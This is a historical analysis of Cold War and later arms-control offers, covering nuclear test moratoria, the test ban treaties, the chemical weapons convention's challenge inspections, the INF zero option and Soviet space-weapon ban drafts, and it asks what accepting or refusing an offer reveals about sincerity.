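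The offer would thus have burdened the two sides over different periods. The United States would have lost Hardtack at once, and the Soviet Union would have lost its chance to catch up later. State Department analysts thought Moscow probably saw a ban as "a relatively cheap way" of keeping other countries from getting the bomb, according to papers in *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003). A ban would also have helped Moscow resist China's requests for nuclear weapons. A government with these selfish reasons could still have made the offer sincerely.

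### The pause and how it ended

Eisenhower's own offer followed the pattern he had criticised. *Memorandum of Conversation Between President Eisenhower and Secretary of State Dulles* (Greene, 1958), written by an aide to Dulles, records that on 10 July 1958 Eisenhower said he would probably have to make a political decision on testing soon, and so was inclined to have the Atomic Energy Commission "tack on" to the Hardtack test series any extra tests it really needed. On 22 August he offered to stop testing for a year from 31 October, when talks would open in Geneva.

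All three powers hurried through more tests in September and October. The Soviet Union used the right to test that it had reserved in March, and Time's *The Atom Nuclear Tests Stop* reported that it meant to continue until it had roughly matched the United States and Britain for the year. Eisenhower (1958) complained on 7 November, in his *Statement by the President Concerning the Continued Testing of Nuclear Weapons*, that Soviet explosions had gone on after the talks began. The Soviet tests then stopped, and none of the three powers tested again for almost three years, although Eisenhower declared at the end of 1959 that the United States was free to resume.

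At first the testing pause was easy for everyone to keep, because each laboratory had new results to study. It had become harder by 1961. President Kennedy later said that American scientists had analysed the data from 1958 so often that they could learn no more from it.

On 10 July 1961 Khrushchev called his weapons scientists to the Kremlin and told them that testing would resume that autumn. Andrei Sakharov, one of the chief designers, argued that the country did not need more tests, and Khrushchev snapped at him for meddling in politics. A Russian account, PRoAtom's *Tsar Bomb 50 Years*, also places the final decision in July. Moscow announced the resumption at the end of August, and Time's *Russia* puts the first explosion 49 hours later. More than 40 tests followed in two months, including one of the largest bomb ever detonated, at about 50 megatons.

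Kennedy told Americans that the Soviet Union had prepared in secret "for many months". The first explosion came seven weeks after the Kremlin meeting, but designers and test crews may well have begun work before Khrushchev told the scientists of the decision. Neither Wellerstein's account nor the Russian one shows that Moscow planned to break the pause when it joined in 1958. Both fit better with a government that was willing to stop testing in 1958 and changed its mind three years later, though this made little difference to a rival caught unprepared.

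Khrushchev also explained the new tests to India's prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, in their first week. According to the Soviet *Record of the Conversation of the Chairman of the Council of Ministers* (1961), he blamed Western threats over Germany, where the two blocs were in crisis over the status of Berlin, and said the Soviet Union had carried out less than a third as many explosions as the West. The next day he added that France had kept testing during the pause and that Western inspection was a cover for espionage. Wellerstein also considers Berlin important, along with pressure from scientists and the military and Khrushchev's wish to look tough while he had few missiles that could reach America.

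Private talk is not always candid, however. According to *Memorandum of Conversation of N.S. Khrushchev with the Prime Minister of India* (1961), Khrushchev assured Nehru that the largest bomb in the series would be 20 megatons. He had admired a model of a much bigger bomb in August, and his crews exploded that bomb at the end of October.

Moscow's public statement accused the United States of being about to resume underground tests. The accusation had a little substance, because American officials had been drafting papers on resumption since June, and a list of August documents published by the State Department includes a memorandum on a possible announcement. But the United States did not test until after the Soviet Union had. American analysts had foreseen the accusation in 1957, when they estimated that a Soviet government in great need of tests would openly denounce a moratorium and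 justify this with false charges against the West, rather than risk getting caught cheating.

In the White House's *Nuclear Testing and Disarmament* (1962), a broadcast text, Kennedy vowed never again to offer "an uninspected moratorium" because, he said, a free society could not keep its best scientists on standby for an experiment that might never happen. If he was right, the Soviet Union could resume testing more easily, so a moratorium burdened the United States more. The record supports him only in part. The United States was testing underground within about two weeks of the first Soviet explosion. It did not test in the atmosphere until April 1962, but some of that delay was Kennedy's own choice.

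### Why the 1963 treaty spared underground tests

Negotiators spent most of the Geneva talks on explosions that no one could confidently tell from earthquakes. The United States wanted inspectors to visit the sites of suspicious tremors, at first 20 times a year. Kennedy eventually considered six or even five visits, and Khrushchev offered two or three. Khrushchev had a reason to limit inspections even if he intended to comply. He wrote in his memoirs that inspectors "would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position".

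The Americans' position rested partly on a mistake. Data from underground tests in 1958 led Air Force analysts to greatly overestimate how common small earthquakes were in the Soviet Union, so Washington announced in January 1959 that a ban would be harder to police than the experts had thought. The Soviet delegation called this a diversion. It was right to challenge the figures, but secrecy around the work kept the error hidden for several years. Dulles admitted in private that the reversal would look like "a breach of faith". He still wanted to keep proposing a complete ban, even if there was only one chance in a hundred that Moscow would accept the terms, so that the Soviet Union would take the blame if the talks failed.

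A ban that left out underground tests avoided the dispute over inspection because other countries could detect explosions in the air without visiting the site. It also suited weapons laboratories. In May 1958 Strauss had suggested that the United States might limit itself to tests without fallout (State Department, *Memorandum of Conversation with Admiral Strauss*, 1958). On the Soviet side, the bomb designer Viktor Adamskii and his colleagues, worried about fallout, pressed their leaders to exempt underground tests. Khrushchev rejected the idea until late spring 1963. In January of that year Kennedy had postponed underground tests during talks, but repeated that he would not accept another indefinite moratorium (Kennedy, *Statement by the President on Postponing Underground Testing in Nevada*, 1963). The Joint Chiefs agreed to support the treaty on condition that underground testing continued.

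The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty on 5 August 1963, after a speech by Kennedy that June had eased relations. It banned tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space. The Americans and Soviets gave up atmospheric tests soon after their busiest two years of testing so far, 1961 and 1962, when they exploded more than 200 bombs between them. They could also afford to continue testing underground, which was more expensive.

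China was still preparing its first bomb when its government, in a statement of 31 July 1963, called the treaty a "big fraud" that would leave the three powers' arsenals and underground tests untouched while binding everyone else. It demanded the complete destruction of nuclear weapons instead. American documents largely support the Chinese suspicion about motive. Kennedy and his advisers saw a test ban as the best way to curb or isolate China's programme, and considered joint military action with Moscow against it. Kennedy's envoy, Averell Harriman, thought that Khrushchev also wanted to isolate the Chinese as the only nation refusing to cooperate.

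But China was wrong if it meant that the signatories would not keep their word. They stopped testing in the atmosphere, which ended the radioactive fallout from their tests. Unlike China and France, which refused to sign, they had just finished such testing and were able to give it up. China exploded its first bomb in October 1964 and held 22 more atmospheric tests by 1980, and France held 50 in the South Pacific.

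### Gorbachev's moratorium

The pause of 1958–61 still shaped American opinion in 1985. The foreword to William Ogle's history of the return to testing described how painful and expensive the experience had been for American testers. That summer Mikhail Gorbachev, the new Soviet leader, announced that his country would stop all nuclear explosions from 6 August, the fortieth anniversary of Hiroshima. He promised to continue the halt until the end of the year, and for longer if the United States joined.

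President Reagan's administration dismissed the offer as propaganda. Officials said the Soviet Union had hurried through its own tests first, much as Eisenhower had said in 1958, and argued that the United States needed to keep testing to be sure its weapons worked. Reagan invited Soviet experts to observe a test in Nevada, which would have placed very little burden on his own programme.

Gorbachev then extended the halt several times while the United States carried out more than 20 tests. The Soviet Union had been testing roughly 20 times a year in the early 1980s, so by the time it resumed on 26 February 1987 it had forgone about 30 tests. Its earlier haste can explain a few months of restraint but hardly almost 19. The extensions were much better evidence that Moscow wanted a ban than the original announcement was, though they could not show that it would have kept to one for decades.

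During the halt Moscow also made a concession on inspection. In May 1986 the Soviet Academy of Sciences agreed with the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, to let American scientists place seismometers near the main Soviet test site at Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan. By July the first instruments were running within about 200 kilometres of the site. Khrushchev, by contrast, had treated foreign inspectors as spies. The agreement was only with a private group, and when testing resumed the Soviet authorities made the Americans switch off their instruments during explosions. Even so, it gave Soviet officials less reason to call such monitoring espionage and American officials less reason to say that Moscow would never allow it.

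### The uneven burden of the 1996 treaty

Governments began negotiating a complete ban in Geneva in January 1994. By then the United States, Russia and Britain had all stopped testing, but the history of testing was very uneven. These are the usual totals, which count joint American and British tests as British:

| Country | Tests before the treaty opened for signature | Last of these tests |
|---|---|---|
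| United States | 1,030 | September 1992 |
| Soviet Union | 715 | October 1990 |
| France | 210 | January 1996 |
| Britain | 45 | November 1991 |
| China | 45 | July 1996 |
| India | 1 | May 1974 |

Hall (2026) recounts in *30 years later* that France and China strained the talks by announcing that they needed a few more tests. Her essay dates the French halt to 1992, but President Jacques Chirac broke that moratorium in 1995 and held six tests in the Pacific despite worldwide protests, the last on 27 January 1996. China held its last test on 29 July, eight weeks before it signed the treaty.

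These final series can be read as a sign that both governments expected to give up testing for good, though critics took them as contempt for the treaty. A government that planned to keep testing in secret, or to leave the treaty after a few years, would have had less need to gather its data quickly and provoke public anger. France wanted the results partly to build computer models that could replace explosions.

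India objected to that kind of preparation. Its delegates argued that countries that had conducted hundreds of tests could keep improving their weapons through computer simulations and laboratory experiments, while a country with one test could not. They called the treaty unequal and wanted a wider ban and a timetable for disarmament. They also resented a clause that kept the treaty from entering into force until 44 named states, including India, had ratified it. India blocked agreement in Geneva in August 1996, so the treaty's supporters took the text to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it on 10 September. India tested again in May 1998, and Pakistan followed within weeks.

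Supporters of the treaty answered that simulation depends on data from old explosions and becomes less reliable the more a design differs from those already tested. Laboratories can use simulation to maintain existing weapons and make modest changes, but few commanders would trust a radically new, untested warhead, so the treaty limits the advanced states too.

That answer weakens India's claim that the treaty required nothing of them, but the unequal starting point remains. American supporters of the ban even cite it as an advantage. When the idea of new American tests came up in 2025, experts told Losey (2025), in *Experts*, that other countries would follow and get a chance to catch up. Eisenhower's science advisers made the same argument 67 years earlier. This advantage makes the United States more likely to comply, and it also explains why India thought the treaty was a bad bargain.

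The US Senate rejected the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1999, even though the treaty would have placed only a small burden on the United States. Opponents argued that nobody could verify compliance. A rival that had judged the American offer by US military interest alone would have wrongly expected the United States to ratify.

### The dispute since 2025

On 30 October 2025 President Trump ordered the Department of War to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. Lewis and Stein (2025), in *A Return to Nuclear Testing*, pointed out that the Department of Energy, not the Department of War, tests warheads, and that some people took the order to mean missile tests. Later statements by the vice president and the defence secretary did not make clear what he meant. The energy secretary, Chris Wright, said the tests under discussion would not involve nuclear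 explosions.

Washington justified the threat by accusing China and Russia of secretly conducting very small nuclear explosions. Daryl Kimball, director of the Arms Control Association, described these charges as unconfirmed in *The CTBT at 30*, a speech he gave on 9 October 2026. The most specific charge concerns China's Lop Nur test site in June 2020, but the seismic data are inconclusive. Kimball said no state was openly violating the treaty.

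The American order, like the fine print in the Soviet announcement of 1958, made one side's restraint depend on what the other did. That condition is reasonable when each side can see what the other is doing, but it is dangerous for tests with very low yields, which are hard to detect, because a government may resume testing in response to a test that never took place.

If the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty were in force, inspectors could visit China's test site at Lop Nur at short notice. By the autumn of 2026 the treaty had 188 signatures, and Kommersant's *Договор, не испытанный временем* (2026) reported that a 179th state had ratified it. It cannot enter into force until 44 specific states have ratified it, and nine of those ratifications were still missing, including those of China, the United States and Russia, which withdrew its ratification in 2023. Moscow blames Washington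 for the delay. The United States is accusing others of breaking a ban while its own failure to ratify helps keep inspectors out, though its ratification alone would not let them in.

On 30 September 2026, the National Nuclear Security Administration set off conventional explosives underground in Nevada to improve its detection of small nuclear tests (NNSA, 2026). In *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally*, Trevithick (2026) linked the experiment to the kind of muffled explosion that the United States suspects China of carrying out. The physicist Edward Teller warned in 1958 that a cheat could hide tests this way.

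*US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits* (Atwood and Winkie, 2026) reports that Washington has also been pressing China for reciprocal visits to nuclear sites. Opening the Nevada site would expose the United States to some scrutiny too, so this offer is more informative about American sincerity than another demand that China explain the 2020 tremor. A Chinese refusal would not prove that China had conducted a nuclear test, because Chinese leaders, like the Soviet leaders who rejected aerial inspection in 1955, may fear what else the visitors would learn.

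## Chemical weapons talks and the test of accepting an offer

A government that doubts its rival's offer can accept it and watch what the rival does next. A sincere proposer will work out the details, while one that was counting on a refusal must carry out a deal it never wanted, change its terms or back out. In 1955 and twice in 1987, Western governments had to decide how to answer a Soviet offer they doubted, and they responded differently each time.

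### The American draft of 1984

On 18 April 1984 Vice-President George Bush presented a draft treaty banning chemical weapons to the Conference on Disarmament, a negotiating body of 40 states in Geneva. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 already forbade states to use such weapons in war, but they could still make and store them. The American draft (CD/500) would have required states to declare their stocks and factories and then destroy them.

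Hidden stocks were the main difficulty. According to the Conference on Disarmament's *Final Record of the Two Hundred and Sixtieth Plenary Meeting* (1984), Bush told the delegates that chemical shells look almost the same as ordinary ones and that nerve gas plants are hard to tell from commercial ones. Inspectors could watch a country destroy its declared weapons, but they also needed a way to look for undeclared ones. Bush proposed an "open invitation", under which each party would open all its military and government-controlled sites to international inspectors at short notice. Diplomats call this a challenge inspection, because one party names a suspicious site and challenges another to open it. The American version became famous as "anywhere, anytime".

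The draft was narrower than that slogan. *The Projected Chemical Weapons Convention*, a guide prepared during the talks by UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, describes the limits. The host would get 48 hours' notice and could not refuse an inspection, but only a five-member panel, with seats for both superpowers, could start one. A separate article let the host refuse inspections of private premises, because the American constitution forbids unreasonable searches.

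This exception made the burden uneven. The Press' *U.S. plan magnifies checks* (1984) reported a complaint by the Soviet news agency Tass that inspectors could enter every Soviet chemical works, because the state owned them all, but not most American ones. In April 1986 the United States extended the duty to any private facility that supplied its government. The Soviet Union still wanted to include every private plant, even those that American companies ran abroad.

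### Did Washington expect a refusal?

Moscow refused at first. In July 1984 its chief negotiator, Viktor Issraelyan, called the draft a setback, according to NZPA-Reuter's *Soviets dash U.S. chemical ban hopes*. Two years later Douglas Feith, a Pentagon official who followed the talks, saw "not much prospect for progress". The Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Stall on Chemical Arms, U.S. Aides Say* described the Soviet refusal of short-notice inspections as a key obstacle.

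Some American officials seem to have wanted that refusal. Gordon Burck reported in the Federation of American Scientists' *Chemical Weapons Convention* (1987) that certain members of the administration had championed the inspections, fully confident that Moscow would reject them. An editorial in the same issue said many analysts had thought the demand was meant to prevent any agreement. Burck did not name the officials, and the Federation was campaigning for a treaty, so this testimony is useful but does not prove what the officials intended.

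President Reagan's secret directive on the draft, the White House's *U.S. Initiative to Ban Chemical Weapons* (1984), partly supports the opposite view. It gave a serious reason for the inspections, which was to make cheats more likely to be caught. It also told officials to work out how to protect sensitive sites unrelated to chemical weapons during short-notice inspections. These precautions would have been unnecessary if Moscow was certain to refuse, so at least some people in the White House thought it might accept. The same directive called for a strategy to keep the American programme of new chemical weapons going until a ban took effect.

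In July 1986 the United States became the first member of the conference to give the others information about its chemical stockpile and its location, according to a chronology by the Federation of American Scientists. An administration that wanted only a Soviet refusal would have had little reason to do that. Most likely, the government was divided, with some officials wanting a ban and others supporting the draft because they thought it would fail.

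### The Soviet acceptance

The Soviet Union gave way in stages. In February 1984 it agreed that inspectors could watch continuously as states destroyed their stocks. During 1986 it accepted inspections to confirm that states had eliminated their weapons factories, and then inspections of the chemical industry. In February 1987 it agreed that every party should declare the location of its stocks at once.

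Challenge inspection came last, on 6 August 1987, when the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, told the Conference on Disarmament that his delegation would now work to make such inspections mandatory, with no right of refusal. The conference's French record of the session, *Compte rendu définitif de la quatre cent vingt-huitième séance* (1987), shows that he also invited the delegates to look at Soviet chemical weapons at the Shikhany military base.

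Accepting an offer in principle can require as little of a government as making one, but the Soviet acceptance included details. The visit to Shikhany took place in October. That month a Soviet negotiator, Nikita Smidovich, said that a challenger could name any location and that inspectors should arrive within 48 hours. The host could suggest another way of answering the suspicion, but the challenger would decide whether it was good enough. These terms went further than the American draft of 1984, which had exempted most private industry.

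### From "anywhere, anytime" to managed access

Burck reported that the Soviet acceptance was causing "intense debate" among American military and intelligence officials. Inspectors looking for nerve gas might see new aircraft or listening stations. The United States had proposed the inspections as a burden on a closed society, and now had to consider what they could reveal about its own secrets.

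For a while the two governments seemed to be converging. In September 1989 they agreed on detailed procedures, and the American delegate called their positions "identical", according to UNIDIR. But the United States had still not decided what it could accept. On 15 July 1991 it joined Britain, Australia and Japan in proposing a new text that gave the inspected country much more control over what inspectors saw.

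These talks produced an approach called managed access. According to a U.S. Army description, it begins when the challenger names a suspected violation and proposes a boundary around the site. The two sides then negotiate a final boundary and an inspection plan that limits where inspectors may go within that boundary.

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in January 1993 and came into force in 1997, combines managed access with a duty to admit inspectors. A host cannot refuse a challenge inspection, although the treaty organisation's Executive Council can stop one within 12 hours if three-quarters of its members vote that the request is frivolous or abusive. Inside the site, the host may remove secret papers, cover equipment and log off computers. It may also limit sample analysis to checking whether particular chemicals are present, and limit inspectors to some of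 the buildings, which they choose at random. If the host withholds full access, it must make every reasonable effort to answer the suspicion in another way.

The host also gets more time than the 48 hours' notice in the American draft. It receives at least 12 hours' notice before the inspectors reach the country and may then take up to 108 hours to let them into the site, or about five days in total. Inspectors can watch the exits while they wait, so moving a large stock of shells would be risky, but the host could more easily remove a few flasks and clean a laboratory.

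By 2025, 28 years after the convention took effect, no member had ever requested a challenge inspection. A government that requests one and finds nothing embarrasses itself, helps the accused, and may face a challenge in return. The threat of inspection could still deter some cheating, but nobody can measure how much. The United States had insisted on inspections that no country could refuse, but in 1998 it weakened the threat further by passing a law that allows its president to refuse an inspection that may threaten national security.

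The American retreat on inspection shows that the government had demanded inspections before it knew what they would mean for the United States. Officials who expect a refusal have little reason to find out, and even the protective measures that Reagan ordered in 1984 had not resolved the problem by the time Moscow accepted. The retreat does not show that Washington never wanted a ban. The United States later ratified the convention and finished destroying its declared stockpile in July 2023.

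### Old stocks, new weapons and the last 2%

The United States had stopped making chemical weapons in 1969, but its army wanted binary weapons to replace the old ones. A binary shell is safer to store because it keeps two less poisonous chemicals apart until someone fires it, when they mix to form nerve agent. Final assembly of the first binary shells began in December 1987, four months after the speech in which Shevardnadze complained about people who drafted a treaty with the left hand and filled binary munitions with the right.

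On 25 September 1989 Bush, by then president, made a new offer at the United Nations. The two superpowers would destroy more than 80% of their stocks before the convention was complete, and 98% within eight years of its entry into force. They would destroy the last 2% by the end of the tenth year, but only if every state capable of making chemical weapons had joined.

The first part of this offer involved almost no sacrifice for the United States. A law already required it to destroy 80–90% of its stockpile, mostly old munitions, by 1997, and it planned to replace about a fifth of the stockpile with binary weapons. Moscow replied that both sides should stop production and, if possible, destroy all their chemical weapons before the treaty. That involved little sacrifice either, since the Soviet Union said it had stopped production in 1987 and had no working plant to destroy its weapons. UNIDIR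 concluded that neither proposal contained anything new.

The remaining 2% was probably 500–800 tons of agent, based on the two sides' figures then in circulation. French officials put the smallest militarily useful stock at about 1,000 tons, so the stock Washington wanted to keep had modest military value. The condition attached to it mattered more, because a single capable state that stayed out of the treaty could have let the superpowers keep chemical weapons indefinitely, and nobody had defined which states were capable. The United States argued that the condition would put pressure on states outside the treaty. But those states could also cite the American stock as their reason for not joining, and no other government supported the idea.

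That autumn Washington also considered asking for the right to keep producing binary weapons after the convention took effect. In December Bush offered to drop that request if Moscow accepted his September plan. He and Gorbachev signed an agreement on 1 June 1990 to reduce their stocks to 5,000 tons each. The Heritage Foundation's *The Chemical Weapons Convention*, a brief hostile to the ban, pointed out that they had not settled how inspectors would confirm the destruction. On 13 May 1991, after the Gulf War, Bush gave up the 2% condition. He also promised that the United States would not use chemical weapons, even in retaliation, once the convention was in force.

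Arab governments objected to a different imbalance. At an international conference in Paris in January 1989, and again as the treaty neared completion, they argued that they should not have to give up chemical weapons while Israel kept nuclear ones. A ban would take away one of the few weapons an Arab state could use to counter Israel's arsenal, while Israel would keep a far more powerful substitute. The argument also suited governments that simply wanted to keep their chemical weapons. Syria joined only in 2013, under the threat of American air strikes, and Egypt has never joined. Israel signed in 1993 but did not ratify. Under Bush's original condition, Egypt's absence could still have justified an American stockpile more than thirty years later.

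### The nerve agents Moscow did not mention

Soviet chemists were developing a new family of nerve agents while their country's diplomats were accepting inspections. Vil Mirzayanov worked at the Moscow institute that designed the agents, and his job was to keep foreign intelligence services from detecting the institute's work. He first wrote about the programme in a Moscow newspaper in October 1991. In September 1992 he and another chemist, Lev Fyodorov, published a fuller account, reporting that the institute had continued to develop and test these weapons after Gorbachev announced an end to production in 1987.

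Russian authorities arrested Mirzayanov in October 1992 and charged him with revealing state secrets, then dropped the case in 1994. The charge made his story more believable, since if he had made up the programme, he would have had no secret to reveal. The agents, which became known as Novichok, were not on the convention's lists of chemicals. The convention bans any poison made as a weapon, whether listed or not, but routine inspections follow the lists.

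Russia signed the convention in January 1993. It declared about 40,000 tons of chemical agent and reported in 2017 that it had destroyed it all, but it never declared the Novichok programme. In March 2018 someone used a Novichok agent in Salisbury, England, against Sergei Skripal, a former Russian officer who had spied for Britain. The British government blamed Russia, which denied both the attack and the programme.

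Shevardnadze may not have known what the institute was doing, or his government may have thought inspectors would never find it. Either way, the Soviet acceptance tested whether the United States wanted its own proposal, but revealed very little about whether the Soviet Union would comply. A strong challenge inspection would have been one of the few legal ways to look for such a programme. Washington gave host countries more control over inspections to protect American secrets, which also protected Russian ones.

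### May 1955

The Soviet Union had tried accepting Western proposals before. The troop ceilings it adopted on 10 May 1955 were part of a package that incorporated much of the Western position. Moscow also accepted most of a British and French timetable under which states would make the bulk of their conventional cuts before a complete ban on nuclear weapons took effect. It offered control posts at ports, railway junctions and airfields to warn of a surprise attack. The French delegate, Jules Moch, said the package looked "too good to be true".

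The American delegate at first welcomed the Soviet move too. The talks then adjourned for the summer, and on 6 September Harold Stassen placed a reservation on every position the United States had taken before. In practice this withdrew the proposals Moscow had just accepted.

Washington had some reason to reconsider. The Soviet package included the demand to close foreign bases, so Moscow had not accepted the proposals unconditionally. Moscow also admitted in the same document that no inspection system could reliably find hidden atomic bombs. But a government that wanted a treaty could have kept its own ceilings and bargained over the bases. Washington withdrew its proposals instead, so the reluctance that Evangelista later found in its documents was already visible at the time.

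### The zero option

In 1981 NATO was preparing to station 572 new American missiles in Western Europe to counter Soviet SS-20 missiles. Large crowds were protesting, and the allies had agreed to the missiles only on condition that the United States also negotiate. Time reported that by midyear the Reagan administration felt it had to at least appear to seek an agreement. On 18 November Reagan proposed the zero option, under which the United States would cancel its missiles if the Soviet Union scrapped all of its own.

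In *Reagan and Nuclear Disarmament*, the historian Lawrence Wittner collected what officials later said about their motives for the zero option. Under this proposal, the Soviet Union would have had to remove about 1,100 missiles in return for a promise not to deploy American ones that did not yet exist. Thomas Graham, a senior arms control official, said the administration chose it to ensure that the talks failed and the deployment went ahead. Others denied this. Richard Perle, the Pentagon official who devised the zero option, recalled that he had trouble persuading the defence secretary, Caspar Weinberger, who "was afraid the Soviets would accept it". Britain's prime minister, Margaret Thatcher, wrote that she had supported it hoping the Soviets would never accept.

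Moscow refused, and by March 1983 Reagan had shelved the zero option in favour of equal numbers on each side. The American missiles began to arrive that November. But in February 1987 Gorbachev dropped his demand that any deal on these missiles also limit Reagan's planned space defences, and he accepted the zero option. When Western governments objected that he would still have more missiles of shorter range, he offered to scrap those too, and Time's *Now Super Zero* described him as "the man who keeps saying yes".

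By then the offer had become more burdensome for the United States, which would have to destroy missiles it had already deployed. But it could hardly refuse. George Shultz, the secretary of state, thought that reversing course after defending the proposal through years of protest would be "political dynamite". Conservatives attacked the deal. The British and West German governments disliked it, but Washington pressed them to accept.

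Both sides still had to remove obstacles. Moscow demanded that the deal include the American warheads for 72 West German missiles, and in late August Chancellor Helmut Kohl agreed to give those missiles up. That same month the United States reduced its demands for inspection, and the final treaty limited inspectors mainly to declared sites. The United States later reduced its inspection demands in the chemical talks as well.

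Reagan and Gorbachev signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty on 8 December 1987. It banned all American and Soviet land-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. By June 1991 the Soviet Union had destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846. The treaty lasted until 2019, when the United States left after accusing Russia of deploying a banned missile.

### What a yes can prove

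A proposer that makes an offer for show is betting that the other side will refuse. Suppose the publicity is worth 1 to the proposer, and it would lose 20 by carrying out the deal or 5 by backing out after an acceptance, which would anger voters and allies. If the other side accepted, the proposer would back out and lose only 5. The offer is therefore worth making as long as the chance of acceptance is below one in five.

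If years of speeches then raise the penalty for backing out to 25, the same proposer is better off carrying out the deal and bearing the burden of 20. It is now bound by an offer it never wanted anyone to accept, which resembles Fearon's tied hands except that the proposer did not intend to commit itself.

The political risk of backing out helps explain the different outcomes. In 1955 the negotiators met in private, and few voters knew enough about the plans to punish a reversal. In 1987 the zero option was famous, and the allies had risked their governments to defend it. The chemical talks fell in between. Washington could not easily abandon a ban it had championed, but few people outside the conference noticed when it narrowed the inspections.

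A proposer's behaviour after its offer is accepted is therefore most informative about its sincerity when it could have backed out with little harm to itself. Few insincere proposers would follow through in that case, so a proposer that does earns a good deal of trust. If backing out would do them significant harm, most insincere proposers would follow through as well. The rival then gets its treaty but learns little about the proposer's motive.

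A proposer may also withdraw a sincere offer because a new government has taken office, or because it has only now discovered a real burden, as American officials did when they imagined inspectors in their own secret sites. The terms it offers instead help show whether it still wants an agreement. A government that wants the ban but fears for its secrets will seek narrower inspections, while one that does not want the ban will raise a new objection each time the other side addresses the last one.

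The accepting side can make its acceptance a better test of the proposer's sincerity by first dropping its own conditions. In 1955 the Soviet demand about bases gave Washington a respectable reason to hesitate. Gorbachev left Washington no such reason in 1987, when he stopped linking a missile deal to space defences. He could do this only because he was prepared to carry out the deal himself, which meant destroying a thousand more missiles than the United States. A government that accepts an offer only to embarrass its rival takes the same risk the rival took in making it, because the rival may go ahead with the deal.

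## Space weapons and the choice of what to ban

A ban can apply equally to every party and still spare the proposer's best weapon if the proposer defines what is banned. Space weapons make this easy because there are several ways to attack a satellite. A direct-ascent missile launches from the ground and hits the satellite without entering orbit. An interceptor can go into orbit and then close in on its target. A government can also station a weapon in orbit beforehand, or use a laser or jammer on the ground to stop a satellite working without breaking it up. Countries hold different mixtures of these weapons, so the wording of a ban affects how much each one gives up.

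Two sides can both call for peace in space while each proposes the ban that suits it. Suppose side A values its ground-launched anti-satellite weapons at 6 and its plans for weapons in orbit at 2, while side B values them at 3 and 9. Leaving aside inspection and substitutes, a ban on weapons in orbit would take 2 from A and 9 from B, while a ban on the ground-launched weapons would take 6 from A and 3 from B.

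### The Soviet drafts of 1981 and 1983

By 1981 the Soviet Union had an orbital interceptor that American officials considered ready for use. The United States had retired its nuclear-armed anti-satellite missiles in 1975 and was developing a small non-nuclear missile for an F-15 fighter to launch. This imbalance had already hampered talks between the two countries in 1978 and 1979. *ASAT Arms Control*, a 1985 study by the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, points out that a short moratorium would have suited the United States, which could have continued its laboratory work while the Soviet Union stopped testing in space. An indefinite test ban, however, might have kept the United States behind.

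In August 1981 the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, sent the United Nations a draft treaty (United Nations, *Conclusion of a Treaty on the Prohibition of the Stationing of Weapons*, 1981). It would have banned stationing weapons of any kind in orbit, on celestial bodies or on reusable manned spacecraft. The only such spacecraft then flying was the American Space Shuttle, which had first flown that April.

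The draft did not restrict weapons based on the ground or launched from aircraft. Both countries could therefore have kept their existing anti-satellite programmes, according to *ASAT Arms Control*, while missile defences based in space would have been illegal. The Soviet interceptor, however, was exempt only on a lenient reading of the draft. It was based on the ground but entered orbit to attack, so on a strict reading it would have become a banned weapon once launched.

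Another clause forbade parties to damage or disturb each other's satellites, but it protected only satellites that complied with the ban. The draft left open who would decide which satellites complied. According to an American strategy paper from that month, in the Reagan Library's *Science/Space, etc* file, Soviet negotiators had earlier called the Shuttle a weapon system and had wanted to deny protection to any satellite acting in a "hostile" manner. The Americans expected this to include reconnaissance satellites.

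William Stearman of the National Security Council staff judged the offer by its timing. In a memo of 12 August 1981, he agreed with State Department analysts that the Shuttle's performance might have prompted it, and added that Moscow typically sought arms control when it saw the United States pulling ahead. He may well have been right, but a government that expects to lose an arms race has good reason to want it stopped, so the offer may still have been sincere.

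Stearman could not have counted everything the Soviet Union would have given up. *Did Star Wars Help End the Cold War?*, by Pavel Podvig, a specialist on Russian nuclear forces, draws on the papers of a senior Soviet defence official. The papers show that Soviet industry had been working since 1976 on two space-based anti-satellite systems, a laser called Skif and a set of interceptors called Kaskad. The 1981 draft would have banned both. The usual American view that the ban would restrain only the United States was therefore wrong, although Moscow was not giving up much, because the laser programme had produced no hardware by 1984.

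A ban on space weapons would also have required Washington to give up less in missile defence in 1981 than it would have later. The United States and the Soviet Union had already promised, in the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, not to develop, test or deploy such defences in space. Washington had more to give up after March 1983, when President Reagan announced the research programme that became the Strategic Defense Initiative.

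On 18 August 1983 the Soviet leader, Yuri Andropov, told visiting American senators that he was ready to go further. The new draft, in the United Nations' *Conclusion of a Treaty on the Prohibition of the Use of Force* (1983), would have barred parties from developing or testing new anti-satellite weapons and required them to scrap those they already had. Unlike the earlier draft, it covered the Soviet Union's own working weapon.

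The draft offered less than it appeared to. It did not define an anti-satellite system, and Moscow had not admitted to owning one. Reason's *Andropov's Orbiting Bombs* remarked at the time that, on the Soviet account, there was nothing to dismantle. The draft also forbade any military use of manned spacecraft, a clause that looks like a joker by Nogee's first test. It would have burdened the United States heavily, because the country planned to launch its military and intelligence satellites on the Shuttle. It was also unnecessary, because other articles already banned weapons in orbit.

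The United States declined to negotiate on either draft. Kenneth Adelman, the director of the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, gave the reasons in a draft letter to Congress (ACDA 1984). The Soviet interceptor was small and flew on a rocket that also launched ordinary spacecraft. The United States did not know how many existed, so the Soviet Union could have hidden some, and even a few would have been a threat because the United States relied on a small number of satellites. Even if the Soviet Union had destroyed all its interceptors, its engineers could quickly have rebuilt a design they trusted. Adelman also pointed to the 100 nuclear interceptors that the 1972 treaty allowed around Moscow, which could have hit satellites passing overhead.

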